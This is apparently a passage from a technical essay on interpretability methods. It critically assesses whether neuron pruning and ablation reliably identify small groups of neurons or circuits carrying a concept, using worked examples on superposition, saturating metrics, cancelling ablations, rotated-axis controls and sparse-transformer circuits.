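The experiment can't support that conclusion. The score compares a feature's highest activation on false statements with its average activation on true ones, so it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are false. The score drops after each ablation partly because it counts ablated features as zero. Most of the rise in perplexity came during the training phase, and training on a narrow set of false statements could cause it without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison with random features. Even without these flaws, the results would cover only one very small model and one artificial kind of lying.

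When Kapelko kept blocking the features chosen in the first cycle, perplexity rose to 120 after one round of training, apparently because training had changed what those features represented. A list of neurons or features from the original model may therefore no longer be accurate after retraining.

A more basic problem with inferring distributed storage from recovery is that a network could recover just as fast whether one neuron had carried the plural or a thousand had. Even if a single neuron had carried it, another could quickly learn to represent it during retraining, since the earlier layers still detect the endings and words that mark a plural. Both Lo and colleagues and Kapelko retrained their models on examples of what they had removed, so the models could have relearned it.

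Fast recovery is a problem for anyone who wants a model to lose a dangerous ability permanently, wherever the ability was stored. Researchers who want to know where it was stored could run more informative experiments. They could retrain the pruned model only on text without the concept. If the concept returned anyway, something of it must have remained in the weights. They could also compare how fast the pruned model relearns the concept with how fast an equally large model learns it for the first time. Faster relearning would not prove that the concept itself had survived, because the pruned model might have kept only simpler features from which the concept is easy to rebuild.

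## What if the concept is spread across many neurons?

How quickly a concept returns after retraining doesn't show how many neurons carried it. It is more direct to treat the concept as a direction in the model's activations and look at how much weight each neuron has in it. Suppose the plural is a direction $w$ with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, so that the squared weights add up to 1. On a plural subject, the activation of each of these neurons is 0.1 higher than on the matched singular one. The plural signal is the projection of this difference onto the direction:

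$$\sum_i w_i\,\Delta m_i=100\times 0.1\times 0.1=1.$$

Any ten of the neurons preserve 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10% of the signal.

A probe trained on those ten neurons would do better than this suggests, because it can learn larger weights. Suppose each activation also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1/6. A probe that reads all 100 neurons can then tell singular from plural 99.9% of the time, and one that reads only ten can do so 83% of the time. The weights in the model's later layers stay fixed during narrowing, so those layers can't compensate in this way and receive only a tenth of the usual signal.

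### Counting the neurons that matter

The participation ratio converts the weights into an effective number of neurons:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}.$$

If $n$ neurons have equal weights and the others have none, the ratio is $n$. It is 100 in the example above, and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight.

The ratio can mislead when the weights are uneven. If one neuron holds half of the squared weight and 50 others hold 1% each, the fourth powers add up to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so the ratio is 1/0.255, or about 3.9. It is this low because taking fourth powers makes the largest weight dominate. A researcher who took the ratio as the size of the core group would keep four neurons and preserve only 53% of the signal, while preserving 90% takes 41 neurons. Reporting how many neurons are needed to reach a stated share of the signal is safer.

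The ratio also depends on the scale of each neuron's activation. In a model like Llama, doubling a neuron's up weights and halving its output vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it doubles the neuron's activation and therefore its weight in a direction calculated from activations. Measuring each neuron's contribution to the output instead avoids this problem.

### What the pruning curves look like

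A researcher can learn more by plotting performance against the number of neurons. For example, three layers might have 100 neurons each. In the "dedicated" layer, five neurons each supply 20% of the signal. In the "redundant" layer, 20 neurons can each supply 20%, but the next layer can't use more than 100%. In the "distributed" layer, all 100 neurons supply 1% each. The table shows how much of the signal remains when the researcher keeps only the best neurons or ablates only those neurons.

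| Number of neurons | Dedicated: keep | Dedicated: ablate | Redundant: keep | Redundant: ablate | Distributed: keep | Distributed: ablate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 18 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 18% | 82% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The keep-only curves for the dedicated and redundant layers are identical, so a sufficiency test can't distinguish the two layers. Their ablation curves differ because the redundant layer loses nothing until the researcher has ablated more than 15 neurons. For the distributed layer, both curves are straight lines.

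Real curves will often be mixtures. The keep-only curve for the direction with one large weight and 50 small ones jumps to 50% with the first neuron, then climbs one percentage point per neuron. The loop reports one neuron if it stops at a threshold of 0.5 and 41 if it stops at 0.9. If a researcher publishes only the final group, readers can't see this long tail.

### How a saturating output hides the spread

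A concept spread across many neurons can look as if it depends on only a few if the output measure levels off. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", and "is" starts 0.5 ahead. With all the neurons active, "are" leads by 9.5, far more than it needs to be the top prediction. The table gives the smallest passing group for each of four tests, assuming these are the only two words in the vocabulary.

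| Test | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| The model prefers the right verb | 6 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.2 | 21 |
| Faithfulness of 0.9, measured on probability | 33 |
| Faithfulness of 0.9, measured on the logit difference | 90 |

The network is the same in every row. A researcher who used accuracy would report a core group of six neurons, although that group carries only 6% of the plural signal and any other six would have worked equally well. Shilov and colleagues used a KL limit of 0.2 for sufficiency, and here a group that lacks 79% of the signal meets that limit.

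Measuring the logit difference avoids this saturation. It also helps to include sentences that make the right answer harder, such as "The parents near the car", where a singular noun comes just before the verb. If "is" started 5 ahead instead of 0.5, even the accuracy test would need 51 neurons. Repeating the search in different orders, as described earlier, would also expose the problem.

### Superposition in a toy model

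In superposition, distributed concepts use overlapping sets of neurons, so a network can represent more of them than if each needed its own set. The toy network in the next table has four neurons and six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of neurons.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Past tense | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
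| Question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computer code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can detect the plural by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2-1)$. This gives 1 for the plural and 0 for each of the other concepts, because none of them activates both neurons. The other five concepts have similar detectors. But if a plural noun appears in computer code, all four neurons are active and all six detectors give 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an example in which only two neurons represent five concepts, using a different combination of activation levels for each. In that example, "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

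In exchange for this interference, the network gains a lot of capacity. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs.

Narrowing on the plural would find neurons 1 and 2. They pass the sufficiency test because keeping only those two preserves the plural signal completely, and they pass the necessity test because ablating them removes it. But ablating them also disables past tense, question, French and legal text, since each of those concepts loses one of its two neurons, and leaves only computer code intact. So perfect scores on both tests don't show that a group is specific to the concept.

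Control text can reveal the damage, but it has to be varied. In a similar network with 100 neurons and a concept for every pair, ablating the two neurons that encode the plural would disable 196 of the other 4,949 concepts. A researcher who checked ten unrelated concepts would miss the damage about two-thirds of the time.

### Early evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reported what they believed to be the first example of this kind of superposition in a real language model. They trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a limited number of neurons from one layer. They lowered this limit in steps from 256 to 1, each time retraining the probe on the neurons with the largest weights. This resembles narrowing,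 but it prunes the probe and leaves the model intact.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases that contain only one of its words. But in a wider range of text, these neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. For "social security", the summed activations of three such neurons separated the term almost perfectly from everything else observed. Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one of them can end at any given token, so the concepts never occur together.

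A neuron that responds to many kinds of text can easily look specialised if a researcher checks only the examples that activate it most. One neuron fired on many different phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest examples across ten billion tokens were the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or code in the Go language. Setting one French neuron to zero increased the 70-million-parameter model's average loss on French sequences by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the same test on a French neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. The difference could mean that the larger model spreads French over more neurons, or that it has other neurons that can compensate for the zeroed one. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that it is very hard to prove that a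 neuron has only one meaning, because a rare second meaning could go unnoticed.

A probe that needs many neurons doesn't prove superposition. A model might have separate neurons for different sports and no neuron for athletes in general. A probe for "athlete" would then need several neurons, though each has a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If there is one neuron per sport, only one should fire for each athlete, whereas in superposition several would. The check doesn't work for a concept such as "living female soccer player", which a model might represent by activating one neuron for each of the three properties.

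These results come from small models and mostly from probes restricted to a single layer, so they are weak evidence about how current models use a concept. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe limited to very few neurons may miss important but redundant ones, so finding them all requires repeated pruning.

### Removing part of a neuron's activity

Concepts that share a neuron may still produce different levels of activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to remove one concept while doing less harm to the others. Its method, NeuronLens, sets a neuron to zero only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept.

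Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on plural subjects, with a standard deviation of 0.2. NeuronLens sets it to zero only when its activation is between 1.5 and 2.5. If the same neuron averages 4 on French text, with the same standard deviation, French is almost unaffected. But if it averages 2.3 on French text, NeuronLens also sets about 84% of the French activations to zero, because they fall within that range.

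NeuronLens was tested on models that sort text into categories, such as news topics, by trying to remove one category at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the targeted category and for the others.

| Model and task | Whole neurons: target | Whole neurons: others | Ranges: target | Ranges: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
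| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia articles | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In all six cases, NeuronLens damages the other categories less on average while removing about as much of the target. Its side effects in Llama are still severe. But for one of the four news categories in GPT-2, accuracy on the other categories fell by 8.0 points with ranges and 2.4 with whole neurons. The probability that the model gave to the right answer on those categories fell by 51 points with ranges and 3.7 with whole neurons. This contradicts the claim by Haider and colleagues that their method protects other concepts better in every setting.

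The side effects in a small core group could be quite different. The "neurons" in these experiments are coordinates of a hidden state near the end of the model, and the method targeted half of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. Some coordinates had almost the same range of activation for every category, so choosing a range can't separate the categories on those coordinates.

Another drawback for narrowing is that whether NeuronLens ablates a neuron depends on the neuron's activation. The pattern of zeros therefore still depends on the input, and later layers could in principle use it. This makes the method better suited to editing a model's behaviour than to finding which neurons carry a concept.

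### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several concepts, even if the network has enough neurons for all of them. For example, in a network with two neurons and two concepts, the plural might raise both activations by 0.71, while the past tense raises the first by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. There is no superposition because the network has as many neurons as concepts.

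Ablating the first neuron on a plural sentence in the present tense leaves activations of 0 and 0.71. The plural signal falls from 1 to 0.5, and the past-tense signal changes from 0 to −0.5, so the ablation weakens the target signal and adds a false one about tense. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own coordinate.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others: a network may represent features as something other than straight directions, or it may combine representations without having separate features. Haider and colleagues also cite evidence that random starting weights can lead a neuron to respond to several concepts even when the network has more neurons than it needs. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't show that a network has too few neurons.

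### Neurons or learned features?

If a concept's direction doesn't line up with individual neurons, a researcher can look for the direction instead. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to do this for many concepts at once. In the earlier example with 100 equal weights, one learned feature could represent the plural, while preserving 90% of the signal with neurons would take 90 of them.

Some of the best evidence for learned features comes from three online experiments that Colin and colleagues ran with 481 people. The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants had to recognise what a unit's most activating images had in common and apply that pattern to new images. They did this more reliably for learned features than for neurons, and the gap grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but only when the comparison used learned features.

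The study shows that people find these features easier to recognise, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. It also relied on each unit's strongest examples, which hid most of what the "Schönhe" neuron responded to. Both networks process images, so the gap may be larger or smaller in language models.

Learned features have several known defects. Shilov and colleagues point out that autoencoders learn to reconstruct a model's activations rather than its computation. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that features often remain polysemantic even when the reconstruction is accurate, though this is one independent researcher's claim. The usual summary scores can fail to show whether an autoencoder has found features that the model learned, because even networks with random weights can produce features that look interpretable.

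A circuit of ten features may look smaller than a group of 100 neurons, but each feature can draw on thousands of neurons. Researchers would also need a separate trained network to find the features, while the 100 neurons are already in the model.

The case for neurons has grown stronger in 2026. Arora and colleagues found that their neuron groups for subject-verb agreement were about as small and as faithful as groups of autoencoder features. In *Neural networks are already clean*, published by Goodfire on 15 October, Nick Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" do one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he can't yet explain 2–4%.

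Cammarata mainly argues that researchers gave up too early on finding what a neuron's examples have in common. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. He also describes a language model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most of what looked like superposition.

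The 90% figure depends on how poles are counted in the audit. A pole is presumably one side of a neuron's range, since the activations of gated neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If so, a neuron with two unrelated functions, one on each side, would count as two clean poles. thezvi adds that the rise from 1.7% in Cammarata's 2023 work to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The models, tools and standards are all different. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2023 study of sparse probes, objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

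Other methods give different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to sort the text that activates a neuron into clusters of meaning, and one version found about five clusters per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's estimate, because the count depends on how closely related meanings must be to be grouped together. "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could count as three clusters or as one job with two offshoots.

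*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) offers something of a compromise by splitting each neuron's weights into finer directions. Its method, ROTATE, turns a neuron's weight vector slightly until a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest of the vocabulary. It then hides those tokens and repeats the process, 50 times per vector. For 71% of the directions in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, text matching the direction's description activated the neuron more than other text did. The figure was 49% for the better of two methods that used autoencoder features, and 25% for a random baseline. But the comparison favours ROTATE, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up neurons. ROTATE also can't be used to determine how many meanings a neuron has, since the researchers set the number of rounds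 in advance.

The other Goodfire publication, *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges and colleagues, 2026), examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Shilov and colleagues summarise it as evidence that the model computes with few neurons at a time, and that a short description of a neuron is enough to predict when it will be strongly active. But strong activations are the easiest to describe, and in a distributed encoding much of the signal may come from weak activations in neurons that mainly encode something else.

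Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a concept could still need many of them. For example, the plural might be spread over 100 neurons that each detect a different kind of plural noun. Cammarata writes that larger models learn narrower neurons, so a broad concept might take more neurons in a larger model. He also expects a concept such as deception to have a finer structure. The small groups that Shilov and colleagues found explain at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of prompts. Much of the other computation may be spread across many neurons, although the search probably missed some small groups.

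### Repeating the search with rotated axes

A researcher can test whether neurons are a good basis for a particular concept by repeating the search with arbitrary directions in their place. Let $m$ be the activations of one layer after subtracting each neuron's average, and let $Q$ be a random rotation, meaning a matrix that turns the axes without changing any lengths. The rotated coordinates are

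$$u=Qm,\qquad m=Q^{\top}u.$$

The researcher scores the coordinates of $u$ as if they were neurons, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero, converts the result back to $m$, adds the averages back and runs the rest of the model. If no coordinates are set to zero, the model behaves exactly as before. The researcher should use the same threshold, examples and pruning schedule as in the original search, and should try several random rotations.

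Rotating a direction at random spreads its weight over all the coordinates. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, the rotated direction has a participation ratio of about 4,800, and keeping 90% of its squared weight takes about 6,400 coordinates. The table shows the expected control results for three ways of encoding the plural, assuming the output responds in proportion to the signal.

| How the neurons carry the plural | Neurons for 90% | Rotated coordinates for 90% |
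|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on 10 neurons | 9 | about 6,400 |
| Equal weights on 100 neurons | 90 | about 6,400 |
| A random direction over the whole layer | about 6,400 | about 6,400 |

If the neuron group is much smaller than the rotated groups, the concept aligns with the neurons to some degree. If the groups are about equally small, the neurons are probably not special, and a lenient threshold or a saturating output more likely explains the small size. In the earlier example with a logit difference of 9.5, passing the accuracy test required only 6% of the signal, which a fairly small number of well-chosen rotated coordinates could also supply.

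Subtracting the averages matters because some neurons are strongly active on almost every input. Without this step, rotation would spread their constant signal over all the coordinates, so setting any coordinate to zero would disturb the model's general processing. The neurons would then do better than the rotated coordinates in the comparison for a reason unrelated to the plural.

Arora and colleagues found a hundredfold gap between hidden units and MLP output coordinates. This gap is some evidence for the conclusion that a successful control would support, but it can't replace the control, because the down-projection is a learned matrix and also reduces the number of coordinates.

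Random axes are also a weak baseline. Beating them shows that neurons are better than an arbitrary choice of axes, but not necessarily the best choice. Any single direction can itself be chosen as an axis, and one coordinate then carries the whole signal. A fair comparison between neurons and learned features therefore has to fix the features in advance, without using the concept's labels, and compare group sizes and side effects over many concepts.

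## Can pruning produce a group that the model does not use?

Yes, pruning can produce a group that the model does not use, because the errors from discarding neurons can cancel out. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to the logit difference between "are" and "is" when the subject is plural. Neuron P adds 3 for any plural subject, and neuron N subtracts 3 when a plural subject comes before "near". Nothing else favours either verb. A researcher who searches only on sentences like "The parents near the car" could discard P and N and keep A. The table shows the logit difference with A active.

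| Discarded neurons ablated | "The parents near the car" | "The parents" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| P and N | 1 | 1 |
| P only | −2 | 1 |
| N only | 4 | 4 |

A scores perfectly on the search sentences, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though the intact model relies on P there, since removing P alone would make it choose "is". On "The parents", A preserves only a quarter of the logit difference.

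In this example, the model already contains a cancelling pair. A search over many neurons can also combine unrelated neurons whose errors happen to cancel. Suppose 20 neurons each change the logit difference by a whole number between −10 and 10, and their effects add up. They form 1,048,576 subsets, but the total effect can take at most 201 values, so each total comes from more than 5,000 subsets on average. If a subset must give the right total on two sentences, the average falls to 26, and with three sentences it falls below one. For Llama's 458,752 neurons, the average stays above one up to about 20,700 sentences. Real effects don't add up this neatly, and no search tries every subset, but a match on a few hundred examples is still weaker evidence that the model uses the group than it seems.

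The risk depends on how the search chooses neurons. A ranking by the size of each neuron's effect would keep P and N, because each has a larger effect than A. Arora and colleagues chose their groups for subject-verb agreement with a single ranking, which is unlikely to exploit cancellation, even though their test ablates everything outside the group at once. A loop that removes neurons in batches can discard cancelling neurons by chance. The risk is greatest with learned masks, because gradient descent adjusts the mask for all the neurons together and can settle on any combination that improves the score.

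### Small circuits in sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used learned masks on models they had trained to be easy to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

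Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They could prune neurons, attention channels, and the points where each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They set each pruned part to its mean activation over the training data. They tuned the search with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. After pruning, they rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to improve its calibration, though they weren't sure this was justified.

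Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

Keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and ablating only the circuit severely reduced it. Passing both tests with so few parts is unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

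Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the ablation tests, because the prediction was about the intact model on inputs outside the task.

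Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, under which any value that a discarded node takes in normal text should be an acceptable replacement. They argue that this matters less than it might seem, because pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for ablations chosen at random, but training a mask to lower the loss will select for the rare combinations that help.

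### A circuit for a task the model cannot do

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The researcher used zero ablation in the later experiments because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

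The researcher then tested whether pruning could find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. The original task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita went outside," with "she" or "he". In a nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss, so the method does favour real behaviour, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model never learned.

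The nonsense circuit passed because the search rewarded correct answers on the task, regardless of the intact model's output. It would fail a test of KL divergence from the intact model, which doesn't give those answers.

The circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit for pronouns kept this head but lost its attention pattern, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining channels were active almost only on names. Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence did not do so in the intact model. Naming this node from its behaviour in the pruned circuit would therefore describe a role that pruning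 created.

The last experiment used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which the model should continue with "her". The search used only sentences in which the two names have different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names are female, the second rule gives "him", which is wrong. The intact model gave the right pronoun for 89% of sentences with different-gender names and 81% with same-gender names, so it must mostly use the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule and got almost every sentence with same-gender names wrong.

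Part of the problem is the rescaling step described in the section on self-repair. Suppose 100 neurons each push the output 0.1 towards the right answer. Keeping only ten of them cuts the total push from 10 to 1, but if pruning also shrinks the whole stream to a tenth of its length, rescaling brings the push back to 10. When the researcher held the scaling factors at their values in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the task with two names, holding the factors fixed improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

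The researcher pointed out that these results are a problem more for the pruning method than for sparse training. The results also come from zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

### Ablating only some of the discarded neurons

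A commenter on the replication, who works on a related method, reported similar problems. The commenter suspected that cancelling ablations might also affect recent work on neurons, but had not checked. The commenter proposed ablating subsets of the discarded neurons, chosen either at random or to do as much damage as possible. In the first example, ablating P alone changes the verb, which shows that A is enough only when P and N are both missing.

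If $N$ is the set of all neurons in scope and $C$ the core group, the full requirement is

$$\max_{S\subseteq N\setminus C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_S)\le\delta,$$

where $p$ is the intact model's output, $q_S$ the output when only the neurons in $S$ are ablated, and $\delta$ the tolerance. The ordinary sufficiency test checks only the largest $S$, which contains every discarded neuron. If the test measures task accuracy instead of KL divergence, the smallest $S$ is informative too. It contains no neurons, so it leaves the model intact, and this is enough to reject the nonsense circuit.

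The gap between the two tests grows with the number of neurons. Suppose a researcher discards 50 neurons that each add 3 to the logit difference and 50 that each subtract 3. Ablating all 100 leaves the logit difference unchanged. Ablating each neuron with probability one-half typically changes it by about 15, and an adversary who chooses which neurons to ablate can change it by 150.

Requiring every subset to pass also means that adding neurons to a passing group can't make it fail, because a larger group leaves fewer subsets to ablate. If the researcher could run the test exactly, one greedy pass would therefore end with a group that contains no smaller passing group.

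The stricter test may leave a larger group than the ordinary test requires. In the earlier XOR network, a single node passes the ordinary test, but the stricter test keeps all five nodes that each break the output when ablated alone. The larger group is the right one for finding which nodes the intact network depends on, but a single node is enough to reproduce the network's output.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test to train a decomposition of a small language model. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. The other pieces should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination. If two pieces can be removed together but not separately, both count as important.

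Testing every combination would take too many runs, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and find others by gradient ascent, which adjusts the ablations step by step to increase the damage. On average, the model uses 205 of about 10,000 active pieces per token. The table shows how much the output differs from the original model's when an adversary chooses how to ablate the unimportant pieces.

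| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The paper calls the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160. Even 0.83 is more than 0.69, which is how much the loss rises when a model goes from certainty to an even split. So the decomposition fails against a persistent adversary even though it was trained to withstand these ablations. Ordinary neurons have not been trained this way, so a core group of them might do worse.

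But complete robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can also break a good group by combining many tiny, irrelevant effects. Suppose the discarded neurons include 10,000 that each randomly raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01 on each sentence. On a single sentence, an adversary can ablate the 5,000 or so that raise it, which lowers the logit difference by about 50. If the adversary has to ablate the same neurons on 100 sentences, most of the effects average out, and the average drop is only about 4. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly require their adversary to make the same choices for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate the decomposition.

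The test takes more compute than ordinary ablation but is practical for a language model. Each random subset takes one run per sentence, and each step of an adversary takes one forward and one backward run per sentence. A search with 50 rounds, 100 sentences and 20 adversarial steps per round needs 100,000 of these forward and backward pairs. At the earlier assumed speed of 100 runs per second, and counting each pair as two or three runs, that takes roughly an hour. Searching in the usual way and applying the test only to the final group takes less compute.

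The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" would be a good test case, because some other neurons in their layers may counteract their effect. Researchers could keep the six active and ablate random subsets of the rest to see whether the six succeed only when all the others are removed at once.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization (2025)* uses subsets differently. To check a group of attention heads involved in off-by-one addition, it removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. This can reveal copies of heads that the circuit is missing, because the full model would still work without a head that the circuit needs. But it wouldn't reveal the cancellation between P and N, since removing A lowers the logit difference to 0 in both the circuit and the full model.

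### Fewer weights without simpler circuits

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning an ordinary trained model makes its circuits simpler, as sparse training seemed to do. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, an image classifier, and retrained it to recover accuracy, then looked for the circuits behind the model's decisions about each of 100 kinds of object.

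Zhang guarded against two of the faults found in the replication. Zhang's search rewarded circuits for matching the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Zhang also prevented the rescaling steps from amplifying what remained after ablation. Without this limit, circuits in the dense model lost much more fidelity than those in the 90% sparse models, which would have made the sparse models' circuits look smaller by comparison.

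The sparse models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because the sparse models had fewer weights overall. When Zhang counted nodes and required every circuit to match its model equally well, the sparse models' circuits were slightly larger. A circuit in the dense model took up 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000, and circuits in the sparse models took up 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more.

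The neurons did not become more selective either. The neurons that mattered most for a class separated it from other images with a score of 0.853 in the dense model and 0.791 in the 70% sparse one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But retraining the dense model without pruning lowered the score further, to 0.773, so the loss came from retraining rather than pruning.

This complicates the result from Gao and colleagues, who measured circuit size mainly in connections. A model with few nonzero weights will tend to have fewer connections even if its circuits contain as many nodes. However, the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two tasks. Zhang's explanation is that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a computation around few connections, while pruning afterwards only removes weights from a computation already organised differently.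 The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it also uses images instead of code.

Zhang also checked circuits without ablating everything outside them. After removing 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang put back only the removed weights inside one class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the right class, totalled over all classes. Putting back the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%. The circuits therefore seem to contain much of what each class depends on.

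### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a group passes without any cancellation, it may still be unclear what the group computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right output on all the test data.

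They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Both interpretations can be valid as long as the neurons in the next layer fit them too. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

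The usual remedy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for XOR, swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the network's output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

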